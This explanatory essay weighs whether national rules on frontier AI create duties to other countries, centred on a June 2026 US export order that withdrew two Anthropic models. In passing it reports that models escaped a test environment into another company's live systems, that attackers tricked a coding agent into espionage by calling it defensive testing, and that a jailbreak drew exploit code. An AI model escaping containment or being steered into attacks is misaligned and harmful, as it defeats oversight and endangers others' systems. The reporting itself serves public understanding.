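# Whether national rules on frontier AI create obligations to other countries

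## How a national decision about AI reaches other countries

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies make them, nearly all in the United States or China, but people in most of the world use them. When the government of a country where these companies work licenses, restricts or permits what they do, it changes what people in other countries can do and what dangers they face. Lawyers, philosophers and diplomats disagree about whether these effects give that government obligations to people outside its borders.

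When a government orders a company to stop serving a model, a hospital abroad that relies on it can lose a tool. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. Anthropic could not quickly sort users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access. Her article names no hospital and describes no harm to a patient, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as a measure of damage.

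Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The hospital is in a dependent state, and its patients had no vote in the American decision and no way to appeal it. But the order may have made them safer, if the model would otherwise have helped criminals break into hospital computers.

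### Where a government can take hold of a model

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the values it has learned. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes them as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model. The weights of a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce but almost nothing to copy. A government that wants to control a model therefore has to consider who holds the weights and whose machines they run on.

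Most people use AI models through hosted access, in which the model stays on the provider's servers and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. The user sends a question and gets an answer but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, never sees the weights or the source code. A government can therefore end access everywhere at once by instructing one company. It can also reverse that decision, because the company still has the model and can turn it back on. The provider can also correct a fault for all users at once.

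An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A government has the most control over such a model before publication and little afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report* that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies people have already made. The developer also cannot make those people install a correction, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. A decision to permit an open release is therefore close to permanent, whereas a government that forbids one can still permit it later. This matters to other countries because the release affects them too.

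A third possibility is that a country controls the export of closed weights. An export control requires permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons, so it could stop a company from sending a copy of its weights to a data centre abroad. American law also has the "deemed export": releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. Such a control would therefore apply to a foreign engineer at the company's head office, but it would not affect the hospital because, as Rozenshtein notes, hosted weights never leave the company's servers. To affect ordinary users, a government has to control the model's dangerous outputs or any use of the running model.

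Woodward and Rogoyski trace a rough progression in US policy from controls on advanced chips in October 2022, to controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, to controls on running models in June 2026. The next administration rescinded the January 2025 rule before its main obligations took effect. An order about a running model can stop somebody's work in the middle of a task, whereas a chip rule limits what a foreign country can build over several years.

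### Restriction and permission both have effects abroad

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. National decisions about AI produce externalities whatever a country decides.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that when a state is cut off from advanced models, its firms lose a means of defence against cyberattack and lose productivity relative to competitors that still have access. In July 2025, for example, a Google system called Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and engineers fixed it before attackers who already knew about it could exploit it. Firms without comparable tools can still be attacked by people who have them.

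How much a cut-off hospital loses depends on what it can use instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, and six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October. A hospital with the staff and computers to run an open-weight model could recover much of what it lost. But access to this substitute also depends on governments. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future ones.

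A country that permits a frontier AI model exposes people in other countries to its misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told the company's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, and used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's work because it invented some results. Anthropic could detect the campaign partly because the model ran as a hosted service. If the attackers had used downloaded weights, no provider would have been monitoring them.

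Accidents can also affect other countries, even when a model has not been released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had got out of what the company believed was an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to seal the environment, and they object to describing the models as "going rogue". A government rule about which models may go on sale would not have covered this failure, because it happened before any sale.

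Competitive pressure is harder to observe. Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. Governments may face similar pressure. If one state lets its companies release models quickly, a stricter state may lose business and still not prevent the release of risky models. But some of this pressure depends on people believing in it. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that the story of a race nobody can risk losing "plays into the hands" of the developers.

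The skill of finding weaknesses in software lets a hospital repair its systems and also lets a criminal break into them. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Any choice a government makes, including doing nothing, therefore affects people in other countries.

### From an effect to an obligation

A national decision can affect people in other countries without the government owing them anything. The hospital's loss of its tool was an effect of the order. The delay to patients' treatment is a reason that officials should take into account when they decide, but other considerations can outweigh it without anyone having done wrong. An obligation is stronger than a reason, because if the state breaks it without a valid excuse, the people it was owed to have a complaint.

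In her chapter *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Anna Stilz considers whether everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. She illustrates the gap between being affected and being entitled to a say with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men propose marriage to a woman, and her choice will deeply affect all of their lives, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Stilz adds that the woman owes it to the suitors to consider their interests and not hurt them gratuitously, but the decision remains hers. Similarly, Harvard University, which turned away 35,315 applicants in 2016, may not reject people because of their race, but it need not let applicants decide whom it admits.

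Stilz's point also applies to frontier models, though a reader may well think that a government's power over another country's hospitals is nothing like a private choice such as marriage. The size of a decision's effects cannot settle who should make it. That also depends on what the decider has a right to do and on the limits that justice puts on that right.

Much depends on whether a decision harms people in another country or only denies them a benefit. Most people think it worse to poison a neighbour's well than to decline to share one's own. By that standard, a government that allows the release of a dangerous model does a greater wrong than one that withholds a useful model from other countries. Withdrawing a model is harder to classify. A hospital that never had the model loses nothing, but one that reorganised its work around the model may be worse off than if it had never started.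 Its complaint is stronger if the producer state encouraged it to rely on the model. The US government promotes American AI technology abroad through bodies that include its development-finance and export-credit agencies, according to Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment five days after the June order.

### Four duties

Claims about what a state owes to outsiders range from mild to very demanding. Four duties illustrate this range, from least to most demanding: to take outsiders' interests into account, to notify and consult them, to prevent serious harm to them, and to accept joint rules. A state that owes such a duty to several other states or their people has a multilateral obligation.

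People defend these duties on legal, moral and political grounds, which are easily confused. A legal ground is a rule that already binds the state through a treaty or customary law, the general practice that states accept as binding. A moral ground would hold even if no such rule existed. Political grounds concern the state's own interests, including its reputation and its need for allies. Strictly speaking, political grounds show that a policy is wise, and a government can act unwisely without wronging anyone.

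**Taking outsiders' interests into account.** Officials must consider how their decision will affect people abroad and give those effects some weight, though they may still decide against the foreigners. Stilz thinks that just about every moral view accepts this much. The legal case is less settled. *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, by the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti (2011), argues that states should have to consider outsiders even where no treaty requires it, because a state is a trustee for humanity as well as for its own citizens. His later essay, *Trustees of Humanity* (2026), finds support in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change, which used the phrase "trustees of humanity". However, the court was writing about duties to future generations, which is a different subject from a hospital's software. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI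 Lab made a simpler, political argument to Nolan, that acting alone may give the United States leverage now but teach its allies to depend on it less.

**Notifying and consulting.** This duty adds a procedure in which the state warns those it will affect and hears them, if possible before it acts. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain had no warning of the ban in June 2026, and that the British government asked for an exemption afterwards. International law has similar rules for other subjects, such as building works on a shared river. The moral argument is that people should be able to speak to a power that can upset their lives. Benvenisti, in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), says this gives foreigners a voice but does not permit one state to intervene in another.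 A practical objection is that if a government is withdrawing a model because someone has found a way around its safeguards, advance notice could prompt others to exploit the flaw. In an emergency, prompt notice to a few trusted governments might be the most the duty can require. The political argument is that a state may lose other countries' trust if it acts without notifying or consulting them. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because Washington could deny access to GPS, and they expect similar duplication in AI.

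**Preventing serious harm.** This duty limits what a state may decide, even if it has consulted other countries. In international law, its main form is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other states. A state can meet this standard even if harm occurs. The duty applies more easily to decisions to allow a model than to decisions to restrict one. Carelessly approving a model that helps attackers looks like a failure of care, but withdrawing a useful service may not count as harm in the legal sense. Stilz resists giving outsiders a vote but accepts a moral limit against imposing significant harm on them. A state may also have a self-interested reason to prevent such harm, since misuse of an open-weight model can hurt people at home too.

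A state that accepts a duty to follow joint rules gives up the final say on some matter, which legally normally requires its consent. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Self-determination as non-domination*, argues on moral grounds that groups whose actions affect one another should belong to a common body that decides how to handle the resulting disputes. Joint rules don't require a joint vote. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke blows into Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together, the Peruvians could outvote the Bolivians and allow the smoke, and a commission that heard both sides might protect the Bolivians better. The political case for joint rules is a bargain, and the Stanford memo sketches one in which the United States offers assured access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. It also lists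 obstacles, including that many countries do not trust American assurances and that some have little to offer in return.

### Sovereignty, self-determination and four answers

Objections to all four duties usually appeal to sovereignty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the word's core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory", and here it means a state's legal authority over its own territory and affairs. Politicians use it more loosely. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes four uses: control over what crosses the border, authority at home, freedom from outside interference, and legal recognition by other states. "AI sovereignty" often means something different. In the Stanford memo, it is essentially a country's ability to carry out choices that serve its interests, for which assured access to foreign models may matter more than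 building its own. A country can therefore lose access to the models it relies on and still keep all its legal sovereignty.

Self-determination is a people's claim to govern itself. Young contrasts her reading of it with the more familiar one, on which a people governs itself when it controls a sphere where outsiders have no authority. She holds that a people must also be free from domination. A people is dominated when others have the power to decide its options without having to answer for it, whether or not they use that power.

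These ideas can be combined into four positions. The first is that each state decides for itself, so foreigners may ask for consideration but are not entitled to it. The second is that self-determination is a relation between peoples, so a country able to switch off another's essential tools must share in regulating that power. The third is that governments must answer to the outsiders they affect, at least by hearing them and giving reasons. The fourth is that obligations come only from agreements that benefit every party, so states have good reason to negotiate but are not bound until they agree.

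The most basic disagreement is over whether having power over people in another country creates duties to them before any agreement is signed. Those who defend state discretion and those who base duties on agreement both say it does not, though the second group expects sensible states to bind themselves fairly often. Young and Benvenisti say it does, but they propose different remedies. Young wants shared institutions between self-governing peoples, while Benvenisti would leave the decision with the national government and require it to listen to the people affected abroad.

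## The US order that withdrew two AI models worldwide in June 2026

The US order that withdrew two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a real case for comparing the four positions. Rozenshtein describes it as the first time a government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. During the eighteen days the order was in effect, foreign leaders, members of Congress and one of Anthropic's customers tried to get it changed or explained.

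### From voluntary testing to a compulsory licence

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave security agencies sixty days to design a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or prior approval for new models.

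Trump also told officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, get covered frontier models where appropriate. The order contains no such provision for hospitals in other countries. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme may miss important models if major developers decline to take part.

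The agencies were still designing this scheme when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small number of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block any request that did not look clearly safe, including many harmless ones.

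Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, nevertheless found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* retells Politico's account of the tense calls that followed between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior officials.

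At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg saw a copy and described it in a story that News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

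For this purpose, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's researchers. It did not forbid Americans from using the models, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Anthropic's older models kept running.

Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps. The first, on 26 June, applied only to Mythos 5. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

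On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that he relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases present and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models was back. The day before, it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 beyond a set of American organisations to its other partners, including foreign ones.

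### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In his account, which Rozenshtein quotes, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, which he said allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". As Sacks tells it, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and used export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. He said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

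Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department.

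Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing new. When the company gave the same task to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. If this is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get elsewhere, including from a company that the US government does not control.

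Each side is an interested party. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to go public and was last valued at more than $900 billion, so it had a lot to lose if people thought its safeguards were weak. The administration was already in court with the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, welcomed the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right.

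Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter, which Bracy quotes, saying that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading, because GPT-5.5 also had the capabilities it described.

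But this evidence concerns only what the Amazon researchers found. Fable 5 contains the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A broader jailbreak might have given the public access to those abilities. Anthropic replies that nobody had found one, though it also says that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. So the two sides disagreed partly about the facts and partly about how much risk from an undiscovered jailbreak a government should accept.

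The dispute's outcome fits both accounts. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurements, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Officials can regard this as the repair they had asked for, while Anthropic can regard it as a concession over a minor fault, with the drawback that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

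### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that the government used export law against Fable 5 because no other tool was available immediately. No American agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a medicine. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least partly from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things. The export law that the government used applies only when the recipient is foreign. Christakis compares the order with the American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which restricted exports but not domestic use.

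The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that BIS administers under it. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. BIS can send one without first publishing a draft rule for comment. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that BIS also does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, to send these letters.

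Lutnick cited two provisions. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. A section of the statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither the regulation nor the statute fits the order well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But a regulation about particular countries is an odd basis for a licence requirement that covers a hospital in Britain, and the firm calls this use of it unprecedented. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department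 had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the statute requires for identifying such technologies.

It is also unclear whether anything was exported. The deemed-export rule applies only if a company "releases" technology or source code. A foreign engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives such a release, but an ordinary user of a hosted model may not. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology that the person never sees. For users abroad, Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS still had all three on its website in June 2026.

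Congress also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such access, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letter. This evidence is only suggestive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

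One of the government's two plausible replies relies on "distillation", in which somebody sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access begins to resemble a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of laborious copying should not be enough to treat access to a model as a transfer.

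Rozenshtein suggested the other reply. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology. This argument would justify blocking certain answers more easily than blocking all foreign users. It also does not match the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled items they would help build.

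The day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the government had at least a plausible legal framework. A later Harvard Law Review essay examined the text and called the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgement is better supported, because the letter was broader than the provisions it cited.

The letter did not breach Executive Order 14409. Section 3(c) limits only what that part of the order authorises, and Trump left agencies' other legal powers intact. But the letter changed what "voluntary" means in practice. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its new model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced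 AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, without an order, so a foreign customer who is left out has no order to challenge.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

One customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order against Anthropic by suing the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion is American, but some of its software developers are Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension. It asked the court to strike down the order and said it would also seek to pause enforcement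 during the case.

Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export statute. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", like books and films, which Congress has protected from controls under the emergency economic powers law. Lutnick cited a different statute, so the second argument was probably weaker.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never decided whether using a hosted model is an export, and the government can make the same argument again. The foreigners in this case had an American employer to sue on their behalf, but a British hospital would have had to show that American law gave it a right to sue.

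### What allies said and asked for

The order applied to close allies as well as rivals. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* cites reports that it covered even Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for safety, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them.

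Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said that the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Two French politicians quoted by Christakis were blunter. The member of parliament Philippe Latombe called the episode a clear case of a "kill switch", and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

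The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" with the United States. President Emmanuel Macron of France was more measured in public. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist". He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He also promised more money for France's AI industry in case cooperation failed.

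Macron appealed mainly to American interests. Stargardter (2026) reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that he said nobody would buy American AI if they feared that somebody could shut it off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, similarly said that Europe's use of the best models was in both sides' interest. Both asked for access and gave reasons why granting it would benefit the United States. In these remarks, neither accused Washington of breaking a legal duty or asked for a vote on American decisions. Governments would behave this way if they thought that obligations come from agreement. Regnier's objection to discrimination against partners comes closer to a claim that allies were entitled to better treatment.

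The leaders discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, could use advanced American models. Diplomats told The National that the talks were "delicate and evolving" (*G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). According to Stargardter, the leaders also issued a joint statement asking finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Arab News presents the scheme as a way for G7 countries to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). India is not a G7 member, but its prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended the summit as a guest.

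Christakis thinks talk of a kill switch aimed at Europe misreads what happened. According to the press reports he relies on, officials first asked Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily for all users, including Americans. Americans then lost access too. He concludes that the order singled out foreigners because export law is written that way, and that the government seems to have been content for nobody to have the models. He also sees some irony in European complaints, since European governments have long argued that states should step in when a model's safeguards fail.

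His argument is persuasive about the order of 12 June but less so about the exemptions two weeks later, which restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations while foreign ones still had to wait. This does not prove that officials meant to favour their own country, since they may have found American organisations easier to vet. But for those days the order treated Americans and foreigners differently in practice as well as on paper.

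Christakis himself criticizes the order for sorting people by nationality rather than by the danger they posed, so that it did not cover an American criminal but took a tool from a French or British expert defending a power grid. He also objects to the secrecy, the lack of notice to allies, and a reported ninety-minute ultimatum. A country in Europe's position may not care much whether Washington was targeting it. On Young's account of domination, what matters is that one government could take the models away without answering to the people who used them.

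### Notice, consultation and criteria

The US government did not notify or consult its allies, and it did not state the criteria for withdrawing or restoring a model. The danger of tipping off attackers might excuse the lack of notice and consultation at the start, but that excuse weakens with time. If officials could negotiate with Anthropic for two and a half weeks, they could also have told allied governments what the problem was. The lack of criteria is harder to excuse, because a government can publish a general standard without revealing any particular flaw.

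Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House complained of the same omissions in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Their twelve questions covered the evidence for the order, the criteria for lifting it, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the fault. None concerned users in other countries or their governments. At the end of the dispute, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its models, warnings about jailbreaks and help with research, but made no similar promises to other governments.

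If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, the United States might still have withdrawn Fable 5 after consulting its allies, and they might have agreed. The case is therefore better evidence about how the United States made the decision than about whether the decision was wrong.

The case is also unusual. The government was quarreling with Anthropic at the time, and because the models ran on hosted services, the company could restore them within a day of the controls ending. The allies complained about losing a useful product, so the case provides little evidence about what a state owes to people it exposes to a dangerous one. The models had been on sale for three days and were unavailable for eighteen, which is too short a time to measure what a lasting withdrawal would do to a country that depended on them.

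## The view that each state decides for itself

Someone could accept every criticism of how Washington handled the June order and still hold that the decision belonged to the United States. On this view, it is often sensible for a government to listen to foreigners, but it owes them no vote, no hearing and no continued access to its companies' models. Most philosophers who lean this way also hold that there are a few things no state may do to anyone, and how much freedom a state has over AI depends a good deal on what those things are.

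### A sphere in which outsiders have no authority

The view rests on the more familiar understanding of self-determination, which Young calls the non-interference model. Under this model, a people's own institutions decide what happens in its territory, and it deals with other peoples only as far as it chooses. Young thinks the model is incomplete, but she grants that running one's own affairs must include a right to challenge anyone else who tries to run them.

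The political theorist Alan Patten sets out the usual reasons for the model in *Self-Determination for National Minorities* (2015). A general rule against interference removes pretexts for war, protects citizens' interest in shaping their own society, and keeps out foreigners who may misjudge what that society needs. The argument from peace applies readily to AI, because a government that claimed authority over another country's models would have one more excuse for sabotaging that country's data centres.

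The argument from citizens' interests is harder to apply to some states than to others. As Patten notes, an authoritarian state may prevent its people from shaping their affairs, and most political theorists therefore prefer a version of self-determination that also requires democratic, or at least inclusive, institutions. The government of China, one of the two producer states, can still appeal to peace and to foreigners' ignorance of Chinese conditions, but it has a weaker claim to be carrying out its people's choices.

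### The argument from accountability

The simplest case for national decision concerns who can punish a government for a mistake:

1. A government should answer for a security decision to the people who bear the consequences.
2. When a government misjudges a frontier model, its own citizens bear most of the consequences.
3. Those citizens can remove the government, whereas foreigners cannot, and foreign officials answer to somebody else.
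4. So the government should make the decision, and outsiders should not share in it.

If a joint body of ten countries had kept Fable 5 on sale and attackers had then used it to shut down American power stations, American voters could not have removed the other nine governments from office. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, drew a similar conclusion in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), saying that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local".

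In practice, politicians seem to respond mainly to the people who elect them. When four members of Congress questioned the June order, they did not ask about users abroad.

The second premise is the weak one. Kratsios also told his audience in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. If the US government withdraws a model from everyone, most of those who lose it may be foreigners. If it permits a dangerous open-weight release, attackers can use copies of the model against any country. Anyone who accepts the first premise therefore has a reason to make the government answer to foreigners as well.

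A defender can reply that bearing the consequences is not enough. Citizens also obey the government's laws and pay for its defence, and it acts in their name. The defender must then explain why that relationship matters so much, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel offered an explanation in his 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice".

### Nagel's argument about common authority

Nagel was answering a puzzle that John Rawls had left. Rawls argued that a just society cannot let inequalities rest on accidents such as the class a person is born into. But the country a person is born in is an accident too, so it may seem that rich countries owe the same kind of justice to the whole world. Nagel thought they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) describes his view, which comes down to this:

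1. People owe one another justice, as opposed to basic decency, only when they live under a common authority that coerces them and does so in their name.
2. No authority of that kind exists above states.
3. So a state owes justice to its own members, and people elsewhere have only humanitarian claims on it.

The phrase "in their name" is essential to the first premise. Citizens are subject to the laws, and officials make those laws on their behalf. Because citizens share responsibility for the laws, they can demand a justification for the inequalities the laws produce. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, quotes Nagel's conclusion about a foreigner whom a country keeps out or whose goods it taxes. The country does not ask the foreigner to accept its laws, so it need only show that its policies do not violate "prepolitical human rights", which people have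 whether or not they share a state.

*Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that humanitarian duties consist of meeting basic needs up to a threshold, without comparing one person's share with another's. Under Nagel's argument, then, a British hospital would have no claim merely because American hospitals have better AI, but it would have one if losing a model left patients without life-saving care that nothing else could provide.

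Nagel's humanitarian duties also include protecting people from assault and murder. He was writing about wealth, but this duty is plainly relevant to a model that helps criminals disable a hospital's equipment. Under his argument, a producer state therefore has more freedom to withhold a useful model than to release a dangerous one.

Rawls took a milder position that is easier to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that peoples should respect one another's independence, keep their treaties, honour human rights and help societies too poor or disorganised to sustain decent institutions. The duty to help ends once every society has such institutions, however unequal the societies remain. But Rawls objected to inequalities that damage relations between peoples. He would have had grounds for concern if a country depended so heavily on American models that it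 could no longer negotiate treaties as an equal.

Critics of Nagel reply that states regularly coerce outsiders. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel point to the World Trade Organization, whose rules a country can escape only by giving up access to world markets. Arash Abizadeh points to border guards, who use force against people with no vote on border policy. The Pomona College notes raise a different worry, that the argument seems to give the subjects of a monarchy a weaker claim to equality than the citizens of a democracy, because they are less responsible for their laws. That would be an odd result, and it would complicate applying Nagel's argument to China.

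The objection about coercion mostly doesn't apply to the June order. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with penalties but demanded nothing of British hospitals, which had been customers. Brian Barry argued in 1982 that trade, however extensive, does not make the traders members of one cooperative scheme with duties of fair play. By that reasoning, a hospital does not become part of American society by subscribing to an American model.

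Nagel's argument gives much less reason to treat Anthropic's foreign researchers in the United States as outsiders, because they live under American law and the order applied to them directly. But they are not citizens, and Nagel might have denied that the government acts in their name.

Nagel's sharp division between full justice and bare humanitarian aid is the least convincing part of his view. Laura Valentini argues that the different kinds of coercion between states give rise to their own principles. A government could then owe foreigners less than it owes its citizens but more than rescue from disaster. Nagel gives good reasons to think Britons have no right to an equal share of American AI, but a right to be told why a service has stopped is a much more modest claim.

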